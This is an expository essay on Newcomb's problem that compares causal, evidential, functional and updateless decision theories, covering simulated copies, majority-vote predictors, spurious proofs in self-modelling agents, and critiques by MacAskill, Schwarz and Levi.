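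The right value of c is not obvious if the predictor only sometimes runs a copy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a predictor that tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor runs a copy of you and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. This predictor is right 75% of the time.

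"Halfers" say that finding yourself in front of the boxes is no evidence about how the coin landed. They give tails a probability of one half and divide it evenly between the original and the copy, so c is one quarter. "Thirders" count choosers. 100 games with heads and 100 with tails would have 300 choosers, 100 of them copies, so c is one third. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of the first waking. Both sides recommend taking one box, which has the higher expected payoff by $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders.

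Thirders and halfers disagree only when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it runs a copy with probability s and otherwise guesses at random, so its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. For a thirder, the credence c that one is the copy is s/(1 + s), which is above 1/1,001 when s is above 0.001 and the accuracy is above 0.5005. This is the same threshold as EDT's in the ordinary problem. For a halfer, c is s/2, so the accuracy has to be above about 0.501 for c to exceed 1/1,001.

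CDT with thirding matches EDT's threshold because of a more general result. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if the only things that depend on your choice are exact copies of you, a thirder who uses CDT never has a reason to depart from the best policy to commit to in advance.

### Three copies and a majority vote

A predictor whose copies are imperfect might run several and go with the majority. Neal works out what to do when there are three. Extra copies would be pointless if they all had to do the same thing, so suppose that the original and the copies each choose at random, taking one box with probability p. (Nozick's predictor would leave the box empty for anyone who did this, but Neal's doesn't.) The probability that at least two copies take one box is:

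- q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The original finds the million with probability q and takes the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is 6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000, which is zero when p(1 − p) is 1/6,000. The payoff is highest at the larger of the two solutions, where p is about 0.99983 and the payoff is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if everyone always took one box. A single copy that takes both boxes can't change the majority, so a very small chance of two-boxing costs almost nothing and occasionally earns the original an extra $1,000.

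Someone who doesn't know which of the four they are would reach the same answer. You are the original with probability 1/4, and then one-boxing costs you $1,000. You are a copy with probability 3/4, but your choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

- (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This sum is zero at the same value of p. At a slightly higher p it would be negative, and you would want to take both boxes more often, while at a slightly lower p it would be positive, and you would want to do so less often.

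Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the original and the copies are one person, who must make the same choice every time. Such a person could get only $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the extra eight cents depends on the original and the copies sometimes choosing differently. They still have something in common, though, because Neal assumes that each expects the others to use the same p.

The same formula shows a weakness in the argument for one-boxing. If you are sure that the other copies will take both boxes, p is zero and the advantage of one-boxing is −$250. You can't change the majority by yourself, so under CDT you should take both boxes too. A group of CDT agents who all expected this of one another would be left with $1,000.

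Cooper and colleagues say that CDT permits a policy if someone who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it, and that several policies can meet this condition. In one of their examples, a complicated prisoner's dilemma between twins, the best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. CDT permits this, but also permits always defecting and even cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available. Thinking you might be a copy makes the best policy acceptable to CDT but doesn't rule out the others.

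### Whether the copy is conscious, and what it wants

This argument assumes that you could be the copy, which requires the copy to have experiences like yours. Neal relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is false, the copy might process the same information without experiencing anything. You would then know that you were not the copy, because you know you are conscious, and Neal thinks you should treat the predictor like a category predictor and take both boxes. The copy would go through the same reasoning, including the part about being conscious, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. Under CDT, this is no reason against two-boxing, because your reasoning does not cause the copy's.

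In the blog post, Aaronson instead defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. Pinching yourself doesn't show which one you are, because the copy does it too. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) adds that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. That makes it hard to say which of the two is really you, but it doesn't show that the predictor has experiences, which is why Neal needs functionalism.

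You don't have to be confident about any of this to take one box. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that functionalism is true, and that if it is, you are as likely to be the copy as the original. Then c is 0.005, five times what CDT requires. But if the transparent box held $900,000, you would need to be about 95% sure of functionalism to take one box.

Neal's table also assumes that the copy wants the original to be rich. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the copy chooses, so the copy will never spend any of the money. If the copy cares only about its own fate, your choice matters to you only if you are the original. You should then choose as if you were the original, and under CDT that again means taking both boxes.

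Aaronson told a commenter that, by assumption, your goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. Neal argues for this instead of assuming it. He says the copy has nearly the same thoughts as the original and never knows that it is not the original, so it would be bizarre for it not to care about the original. He also points out that people change from minute to minute, and that someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their future self. You might reply that you will become your future self, whereas the copy will never become the original.

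But the copy needs to care only a little about the original. At even odds, CDT recommends one box if the copy values a dollar for the original more than a tenth of a cent for itself. The problem also disappears if your goal isn't about yourself. Neal gives the example of someone who always meant to give the money to charity, and so wants the original to have the million whether they are the original or the copy.

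This scenario may also no longer be Newcomb's problem. Under the rules, the predictor has already filled the boxes when you choose, which is false if you are the copy. Neal accepts that this may break the rules, and says that if it does, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is impossible.

### Whether a predictor could make such a copy

To make the copy, the predictor would have to measure your brain and body in great detail, along with the room where you will think. It would also have to run the simulation quickly enough to fill the boxes before you begin. The room would need to be sealed off from the outside world, because even small events can change a decision. Neal's examples are a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation and a memory that happens to surface.

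If the world obeyed classical physics, this would be possible in principle, because measurements could be as precise as the predictor liked. But according to quantum mechanics, no procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state (the no-cloning theorem). Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement reveals only a little of the information in the state, and the rest is lost.

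The theorem prevents this kind of prediction only if people's choices depend on such fine detail. Aaronson thinks there is overwhelming evidence that the brain's large-scale computation is classical, but he leaves open whether the brain amplifies microscopic quantum events enough to affect what people do. He doesn't think practical difficulties could settle the question, because we can always imagine better scanners. He therefore thinks any real barrier has to come from the laws of physics. He also warns that the philosophical puzzles copying would create are not evidence that minds can't be copied.

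Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very similar to you. But for some people, small errors in the copy's memories or the timing of its reactions would often make it choose differently.

The advantage of one-boxing also depends on where the predictor's errors come from. The figure of $499,500 assumes that the predictor always acts on the copy's choice, but Neal imagines a predictor whose careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the copying is perfect and only the assistant makes mistakes, a copy that takes one box raises the probability of the million from 1 − R to R. For an agent equally likely to be the copy or the original, the advantage under CDT is then 500,000(2R − 1) − 500 dollars. This is $199,500 when R is 0.7, and it is positive whenever R is above 0.5005.

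The assistant's mistakes are equally likely for everyone, but copying errors may not be. For example, the copying might go wrong whenever a participant thinks of one particular argument. Neal says that errors like this would undermine the scenario. Someone who had thought of that argument could no longer assume that the predictor's record applied to them.

These physical limits do not apply to a program. As Neal notes, digital computers are designed in a way that makes exact copying easy, so a predictor could run a duplicate of an AI on a faster machine, in the same artificial surroundings, and predict its choice correctly every time. Neal does not assume that an AI should choose as a human should. One difficulty is whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or only one. If they would produce two, a single computer that performs every step twice to catch hardware errors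 might also contain two. If they would produce only one, it is unclear whether a barely visible change of colour in one run's surroundings would create a second. The even odds come from counting two choosers, so it is hard to say what probability an AI should assign to being the duplicate.

### Predictors that don't run a copy of you

A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, and might need to model only a small part of your brain to do so. Aaronson replied that you can base your choice on anything you like. In the post's example, you think of a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, find that their names have 27 letters in total, and take one box because 27 is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would have to know your memories and what might bring them to mind. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after "complete",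 the computer science term for a problem whose solution would also solve every other problem in its class.

This is a good argument that a predictor who is right about everybody needs a detailed model of the people who choose in such ways. It doesn't show that the predictor needs such a model of you, if you choose in a more ordinary way. The same commenter imagined that Aaronson's solution became famous, so that the predictor could check whether you knew and accepted it, and put the million in the box without simulating anyone. You would not be a copy, so CDT would tell you to take both boxes. Aaronson replied only with a joke. Neal puts the burden of proof on those who want a paradox, who he says should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation.

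A predictor might also simulate someone who reasons exactly as you do but has different goals. For example, the copy might want postage stamps and choose between boxes of stamps. If you knew this and noticed that you wanted money, you would know that you were the original, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. One reply is that you usually won't know this. If you know only that the predictor is nearly always right, you can't rule out being a copy with your own goals. This reply supports one-boxing only for agents who don't know how the predictor works.

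Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty, in which twins facing a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. If each twin thinks they could only be someone who sees what they see, they can tell from the shoes which twin they are, and CDT can't justify cooperating. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent treat anything whose choices depend on the agent's own choices as something it might be. They suggest this could even include the prediction when the predictor simulates nobody, because the prediction will match the agent's choice just as an exact copy's choice would.

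This is harder to believe of a predictor that proves a theorem about an agent's code. The toy program described earlier multiplies two particular numbers, but the proof about it does not, and no part of the proof faces the boxes or considers what to do. Aaronson's definition would count such a predictor as another "you", since it can predict your behaviour, but that gives you little reason to wonder whether you are a proof.

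The approach of Cooper and colleagues also requires the other choices in the problem to change continuously as you change the probability of your own. They prove that if those choices can jump suddenly, there is a problem in which CDT rejects the best policy, whatever probabilities you assign to being each thing you might be. They assume only that you give some probability to being any exact copy of you that might exist, and none to being something that can't exist.

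The simulation argument recommends one box for a different reason than theories such as FDT do. In the simulation argument, you affect either the prediction or the original's act, but you don't know which, because you don't know whether you are the simulation or the original. FDT treats your decision as settling both at once, so its reasoning doesn't require the predictor to have run a copy of you.

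## The view that the prediction depends logically on the decision

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, recommends taking one box even against a predictor that never runs a copy of you, such as one that proves a theorem about your code. They treat your decision function as a fixed mathematical function. You carry it out when you decide, and an accurate predictor has a model of it. On this view, you should choose the output that would have the best results if it were the output everywhere the function is computed or modelled.

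The theory had several forerunners. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains similar ideas, as does Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", in which a decision can control the world from places besides the agent's own location. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent has to work out for itself what depends on its decision. Nesov (2010) explains in *Controlling Constant Programs* that Dai did not specify how the agent does this, and that Vladimir Slepnev then supplied an algorithm that searches for proofs.

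### Two calculators

If one of the two calculators working out 6,288 + 1,048 shows 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. You can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit. Both displays depend on the same sum, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, or logical dependence.

The two calculators' displays would match even without an ordinary common cause, such as the history that any two calculators on Earth share. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this by imagining the second calculator on the other side of the universe, where aliens discovered arithmetic independently. By contrast, suppose that a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. This correlation is only statistical, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

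In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of you is like the second calculator. The model could be a simulation, a mental picture or notes on paper. If it is accurate, the same function determines both its result and your act. Errors in the model weaken this link without removing it.

### The decision rule

FDT's rule looks much like CDT's. Both use an operation called "do", devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a diagram in which arrows show what depends on what. To evaluate an option, it sets one variable by hand, recalculates everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone. CDT sets the variable for the agent's physical act, and FDT sets the variable for the output of the decision function. The three theories choose the act *a* that gives the highest value of:

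- EDT: E(V | ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is the expected value, V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities, G is the diagram and x is what the agent has observed. (If there are observations, EDT and CDT also condition on x.) The FDT formula refers to the function that the agent is still computing. This is not circular, because FDT(P, G, x) only names an output that the agent doesn't know yet. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

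Yudkowsky and Soares apply the rule to a predictor with an accuracy of 0.99:

1. Set the function's output to one-boxing. One arrow leads from the function to the act and another leads to the prediction, so the agent takes one box and the probability of the million is 0.99. The expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.
2. Set the output to two-boxing. The agent takes both boxes, and the probability of the million is now 0.01. The expected value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.
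3. Return the output with the higher value, which is one-boxing.

EDT gives the same two figures by treating the act as evidence about the prediction, whereas FDT derives them from the arrow between the function and the prediction.

An FDT agent who has been through these steps is almost certain to take one box, so it is about 99% sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives it no reason to take both boxes, because it could take both only if its function returned two-boxing, which the predictor would probably have foreseen. They compare CDT's dominance argument to asking what would happen if a working calculator showed 3,159 while the sum was still 7,336.

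The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, thinks this misdescribes CDT. He explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a causal decision theorist who imagines you taking one box also imagines your decision function returning one-boxing, and keeps only the contents of the box the same. This situation is possible if the predictor is sometimes wrong, so the calculator comparison doesn't show that CDT considers impossible cases. The disagreement is about whether to imagine the prediction changing along with your decision.

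### Why an FDT agent smokes

FDT recommends smoking in the smoking lesion case. The agent's diagram has an arrow from its decision function to smoking but none from the function to cancer, because the lesion does not predict the agent's decision. A different output from the function would leave the probability of cancer unchanged, so the agent may as well smoke and enjoy it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and smoke, but FDT recommends both using a single rule.

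Yudkowsky and Soares don't think much of the smoking case, though. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. They prefer a case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether this is true and predicts whether you would pay $1,000 if it sent you a letter asking for money. It sends the letter only in two cases:

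- You have no termites and you will pay.
- You have termites and you will not pay.

The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives it pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites. But paying has no effect on the termites. Agents who are disposed to pay just get the letter when their houses are sound, and it costs them $1,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, since agents can't learn anything about their houses from knowing their own desires. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. In FDT's diagram, an arrow leads from the decision function to the sending of the letter, but none leads to the termites. So FDT does not treat everything correlated with a predictor's behaviour as depending on the agent.

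Yudkowsky's argument from precommitment is meant to show that even CDT treats predictors and lesions differently. Suppose you offer a CDT agent two binding contracts. The first commits it to taking one box and takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction. The second commits it to not smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. The agent would sign the first contract, because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. It would reject the second, because signing would deprive it of smoking without reducing its risk of cancer.

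This shows that the two cases differ in a way that matters to CDT. It doesn't show that someone who never signed a contract should take one box, because a CDT agent can say that the contract works only by influencing a prediction the predictor hasn't made yet. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to act as though you had committed yourself.

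The contracts are also a useful test of other predictors. A category predictor that uses only your nationality would make the same prediction whether or not you signed, so a CDT agent would not sign. FDT also recommends taking both boxes against this predictor, because the prediction does not depend on your decision function.

### A world program that calls the agent

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short computer program. Here is a slightly expanded version, in which 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both:

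```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    act = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if act == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The world program calls the agent's function once for the prediction and once for the act. Neither the world program nor the agent's function takes any input, so their code already determines what they will return. The agent can read both, and its task is to make the world program return as large a number as possible.

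The agent can't do this by running the world program, because that program would call the agent, which would run the world program again, and so on forever. Slepnev's agent instead searches all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then picks the statement with the largest U and returns the corresponding A.

In this case the proofs are easy. If agent() returns 1, both calls return 1, because they run the same code. The opaque box then contains $1,000,000, and the agent gets that amount. If agent() returns 2, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore returns 1.

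One of these two statements has a false premise, since the agent never returns 2, and in logic anything follows from a false premise. But the agent can't also prove that it would get a billion dollars by returning 2, unless its axioms are inconsistent. If it found such a proof, it would return 2, which would make the premise true. The world program would then have to return a billion, but its code makes it return 1,000 in that case, which is a contradiction.

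Nesov changes the program so that the predictor runs a different function, agent2(), which always gives the same answer as agent() but may not resemble it otherwise. The agent now has to prove that the two functions agree before it can work out what its own output implies. Nesov thinks agents should always have to infer what depends on their decisions. If a programmer instead writes the act as an explicit input to the world program, this can make it seem that the agent controls only the act.

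The two programs also show where CDT and UDT differ. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* compares calling the same function twice to being unsure whether one is the original or the copy. In that case, even CDT can recommend taking one box. If the predictor runs a separate function and the agent knows which call is its own, CDT recommends taking both.

We can add a category predictor to this picture by replacing the first call with a line that looks up the agent's group in a table and finds "1". The agent can now prove from the code alone that returning 1 gives $1,000,000 and returning 2 gives $1,001,000, so it returns 2.

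### Choosing before you look

UDT evaluates policies, which specify what to do for each thing you might observe. According to UDT, you should choose the policy that is best given the probabilities you had before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, though their paper mostly uses acts.

This matters in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see that both boxes are full. Suppose you see the million. CDT and EDT both tell you to take both boxes, since you will certainly get $1,000 more. FDT tells you to take one. It compares the outcomes of the two policies, assuming an accuracy of 0.99 and that you take both boxes whenever the second is empty:

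- Take one box if both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- Take both boxes if both are full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The second sum gives most of its weight to a case where the box is empty, even though you can see that it is full. FDT treats what you see as partly a result of how you would respond to seeing it.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to FDT with a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box is free, and the right-hand box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put a bomb in the left-hand box if the simulation took the right-hand one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. You see a bomb in the left-hand box, and the predictor has left a note explaining that you were expected to take the right-hand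 one. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because people who would do this almost always find no bomb and save $100. MacAskill argues that if you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should choose the one with the better result.

The researcher Abram Demski replied that the problem also includes the process that put you in front of the bomb, which could have turned out differently. Demski thinks we should judge a policy by how well it does across all the ways the process could go, and by that standard taking the left-hand box is excellent.

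MacAskill had already objected to using earlier probabilities in this way. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, it would be absurd to choose avocado because of what you used to think. Demski answered that "choose whichever you turn out to like" is also a policy, and that it does better than "always choose avocado" even by your earlier probabilities. This answers the sandwich example, but it works less well for the bomb case, because the person looking at the bomb has no use for the money that other versions of them would have saved.

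Another commenter pointed out that if the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, UDT recommends the policy of taking that box when it is empty and paying $100 when it contains a bomb, so you survive. The conflict arises only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb.

### What someone has to tell the agent

The FDT formula works only if the agent already has a correct diagram. Pearl developed methods for inferring causal arrows from observations and experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for logical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In the *Journal of Philosophy* version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also rely on logical dependence and assume that different implementations of a function would give the same result even in imagined cases.

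A second difficulty is that a function can't return anything other than what it returns. If your decision function returns one-boxing in this situation, supposing that it returns two-boxing is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Philosophers call this a counterpossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that the theory of counterfactual reasoning they needed did not exist yet.

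Schwarz thinks this could ruin FDT. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT agents did the same, they could conclude that two-boxing would leave the second box empty, and also that it would leave a million dollars or a round square inside. Supposing the impossible would also make their probabilities incoherent. They would still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies the function's actual output, but also certain that the function returned something else.

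Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason well enough about mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, even though either the statement or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent only has to consider how particular predictions would change if its output were different, not every kind of impossibility. The agent changes one variable in the diagram and follows the arrows, without deriving everything that logically follows, so it never concludes that there is a round square in the box. This answers the worry that anything could follow, but only because whoever drew the diagram has already decided what follows. It doesn't explain what makes a diagram correct.

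Schwarz suggests that the agent avoid the impossibility by supposing instead, "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here," which could easily be true or false. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They objected that the agent would still have to imagine its predictors forecasting the new function instead of the old one.

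This objection is weak for a predictor that examined you beforehand. If you had been a different kind of agent, the examination would have found that, and the prediction would have changed through ordinary cause and effect. The objection is stronger if the other party never examined you and only carries out the same function, as a twin might in a prisoner's dilemma. Your being different would not make the twin different, so Schwarz's supposition seems to lose the link that FDT is meant to preserve.

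### Proofs that make themselves true

Agents that search for proofs don't need anyone to give them a diagram, but they can mislead themselves. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own code and searches for a proof of what it would get from each choice. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10.

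Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that my search finds a proof of S. Then I will take the $5.
2. I will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. I will not take the $10, so the second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic.
4. So if my search finds a proof of S, S is true.

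By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S if it searches long enough, and takes the $5 without making an error in logic. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would be worthless, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5.

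Slepnev's original agent would avoid this trap because it collects all the proofs it can find before it acts, including the easy proof that taking the $10 pays $10. But the argument that protects it guarantees only that the agent is right about the act it chooses. What the agent proves about the other act may be true only because it never takes that act. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that checks a proof supplied to it and acts on the proof if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof that leads it to do the wrong thing. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem, and Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies it as a danger for agents that know too much about themselves.

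Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the danger. A commenter on Slepnev's first post imagined a world program that pays the agent 1,000 if it returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of two statements, that if it returns 1 it gets 1, and that if it returns 2 it gets 5. It returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, because an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the agent didn't return 1. Checking whether the agent's beliefs were true therefore couldn't correct it.

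Demski and Garrabrant also considered making the agent less certain of its situation. If it is 95% sure that it faces the choice between $5 and $10, it can still make the same mistake about that case. Searching for short proofs first doesn't solve the problem either, since spurious proofs can be short. If the world program is complicated, the spurious proof may even be the shortest, because it can leave out the program's details.

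One safeguard is what Nesov and others call the "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately does anything it proves it will not do. A consistent system then can't contain a proof that the agent will not take the $10. The rule also breaks the argument above at step 1, because finding a proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5. To rule out taking the $10 because of the chicken rule, the agent would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, which it can't do. But the rule guards against only a particular kind of proof, and it provides no criterion for when a belief about an act the agent never performs is reasonable.

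### Where a crude cue becomes a model

MacAskill's other objections are about which predictors make predictions that depend logically on your decision. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only whether you are Scottish or English. This predictor doesn't model your decision function, so FDT recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would be like this, and that FDT therefore fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem it was supposed to solve.

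Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill replied that the intuition for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. But Neal's category predictor gives some reason to doubt that intuition, since nobody can join the favoured group by taking one box. An FDT supporter can recommend two-boxing in such cases and still argue for one-boxing against a predictor that models the decision.

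MacAskill then argues that FDT has to draw an arbitrary line. Suppose some physical condition, like the lesion, both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the condition doesn't directly affect the box, but someone checks for it and fills the box if they find it. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, because a person is making a prediction, and asks why it should matter that the causal chain passes through a person.

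FDT's supporters can reject that description. Someone who only checks for a physical condition isn't modelling your decision, so FDT can recommend two-boxing in both cases.

MacAskill's second version of the argument is harder to answer. It considers a long series of predictors, from a crude physical cue to a full model of you, each only slightly more sophisticated than the last. FDT recommends two-boxing at the start of the series and one-boxing at the end, so a tiny physical change somewhere in the series must reverse its recommendation.

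The best reply builds on Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. Suppose a predictor acts on an accurate model of your decision with probability d, and otherwise on something that doesn't depend on your decision. Under FDT, the advantage of one-boxing is 1,000,000d − 1,000 dollars, which rises smoothly with d and becomes positive when d is above 0.001. The recommendation changes suddenly at that point, but the two choices are almost equally good there. EDT's recommendation changes in the same way when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. The reply works if modelling comes in degrees that can be measured by a number like d, but nobody has shown how to measure it for a predictor that only partly understands you.

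MacAskill's deepest objection to FDT is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. It would show −7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. If the sign means what it means to us, this calculator computes the negative of the sum, which is a different function from ours. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the calculator itself determines which description is right. If the same is true of brains and predictors, FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

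A loose standard for what counts as computing a function also carries a risk. On many accounts of computation, a physical process computes a great many functions at once, so some part of the US economy might happen to compute your decision function. If you imagined a different output, you would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

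Demski replied that FDT was deliberately vague, as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and that other decision theories face similar problems when they apply to agents that are computer programs. The programming version offers a more direct answer. Suppose the predictor's function uses 2 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, like a calculator with its signs reversed. The world program must then fill the opaque box when that function returns 2, or it would not be Newcomb's problem. The agent proves what its output implies for the whole program, including the line that fills the box, so it gets the same answer whatever anyone takes the symbols to mean. The code determines whether the amount of money follows from the agent's output, which is what matters. For a human agent and a human predictor, though, someone first has to describe the world as a program, and MacAskill's question becomes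 which description to use.

### Whether FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want. In reply, Schwarz describes a case in which you know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in your position would not have children and would have a much better life.

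A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the story is inconsistent if your father's choice is certain to match yours, because his father must have faced the same choice, and so on without end. If the match is only probable, the reader added, following FDT at least makes it more likely that you exist. Schwarz had meant the probable version, and couldn't see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. As in the argument over "Why ain'cha rich?", the two disagree about which players to compare. Schwarz compares people who exist and have to choose, while the reader also counts those who might never have been born.

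MacAskill thinks much of FDT's appeal survives if we judge acts and characters separately, both by their causal effects. If someone is going to predict what you do, it may be best to be the sort of person who takes one box, even though taking both remains the better act once the boxes are in front of you. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the two sides as being at an impasse and proposes reading FDT as a theory about commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more than that. CDT recommends that its followers stop using it in future problems of this kind if they can, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe the correct theory of rational choice would recommend abandoning itself.

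## The view that the usual statement leaves the answer open

Some writers think the usual statement of Newcomb's problem fits several problems with different answers, because it doesn't fully specify how the prediction relates to what the player does. One-boxers and two-boxers could then each be right about the problem they have in mind, rather than disagreeing about a single problem, as the arguments so far assume.

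### How accurate, and about whom

In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi found no determinate answer because a predictor's overall accuracy doesn't settle how often it is right about one-boxers.

Suppose 10,000 people play and 9,900 of them take both boxes. A predictor that always predicts "both boxes" is right 99% of the time. A more skilful predictor that recognises all 100 one-boxers but mistakes 100 of the two-boxers for one-boxers is also right 99% of the time.

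| | Always predicts "both boxes" | Recognises every one-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about one-boxers | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Correct about two-boxers | 9,900 of 9,900 | 9,800 of 9,900 |
| Value of one box under EDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of both boxes under EDT | $1,000 | about $11,100 |

CDT recommends both boxes against either predictor, while EDT's recommendation changes, but only if the predictor gets almost every one-boxer wrong. If 99% of people take both boxes and the overall accuracy is 99%, EDT recommends one box as long as the predictor recognises more than about one in a thousand one-boxers.

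A fuller statement of the problem can remove the ambiguity. In the version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), you have watched a thousand games in which some people took one box and others took both, and the predictor was right every time. You would still learn little about its accuracy with one-boxers if only two or three of those people had taken one box.

The usual statement also leaves out how much the predictor knows about you that you don't know yourself. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a predictor that has all your information and possibly more. It works out a probability that you will take one box, and then puts the million in the opaque box with that same probability. Let p be your own probability that you will take one box, and σ² the variance of the predictor's probability, as you see it. Hoang proves that one-boxing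 has the higher conditional expected value, which is EDT's standard, if:

- σ² / (p(1 − p)) > 1,000 / 1,000,000

Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and you expect the predictor's probability to be either 90% or 10%. The left-hand side is then 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, far above the required 0.001. Taking one box would raise your probability that the million is there from 50% to 82%, and taking both would lower it to 18%. If the predictor knows no more than you do, its probability is also 50%, so your choice is no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both. But if the predictor knows only slightly more than you do, so that you expect its probability to be about 51.6% or 48.4%, EDT recommends taking one.

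### Two sets of probabilities

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert, a researcher at NASA, and Benford, a physicist who had written papers with Newcomb, find a different ambiguity. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Benford recalls that Newcomb himself would have taken one box, seeing no reason to "fight a God-like being".

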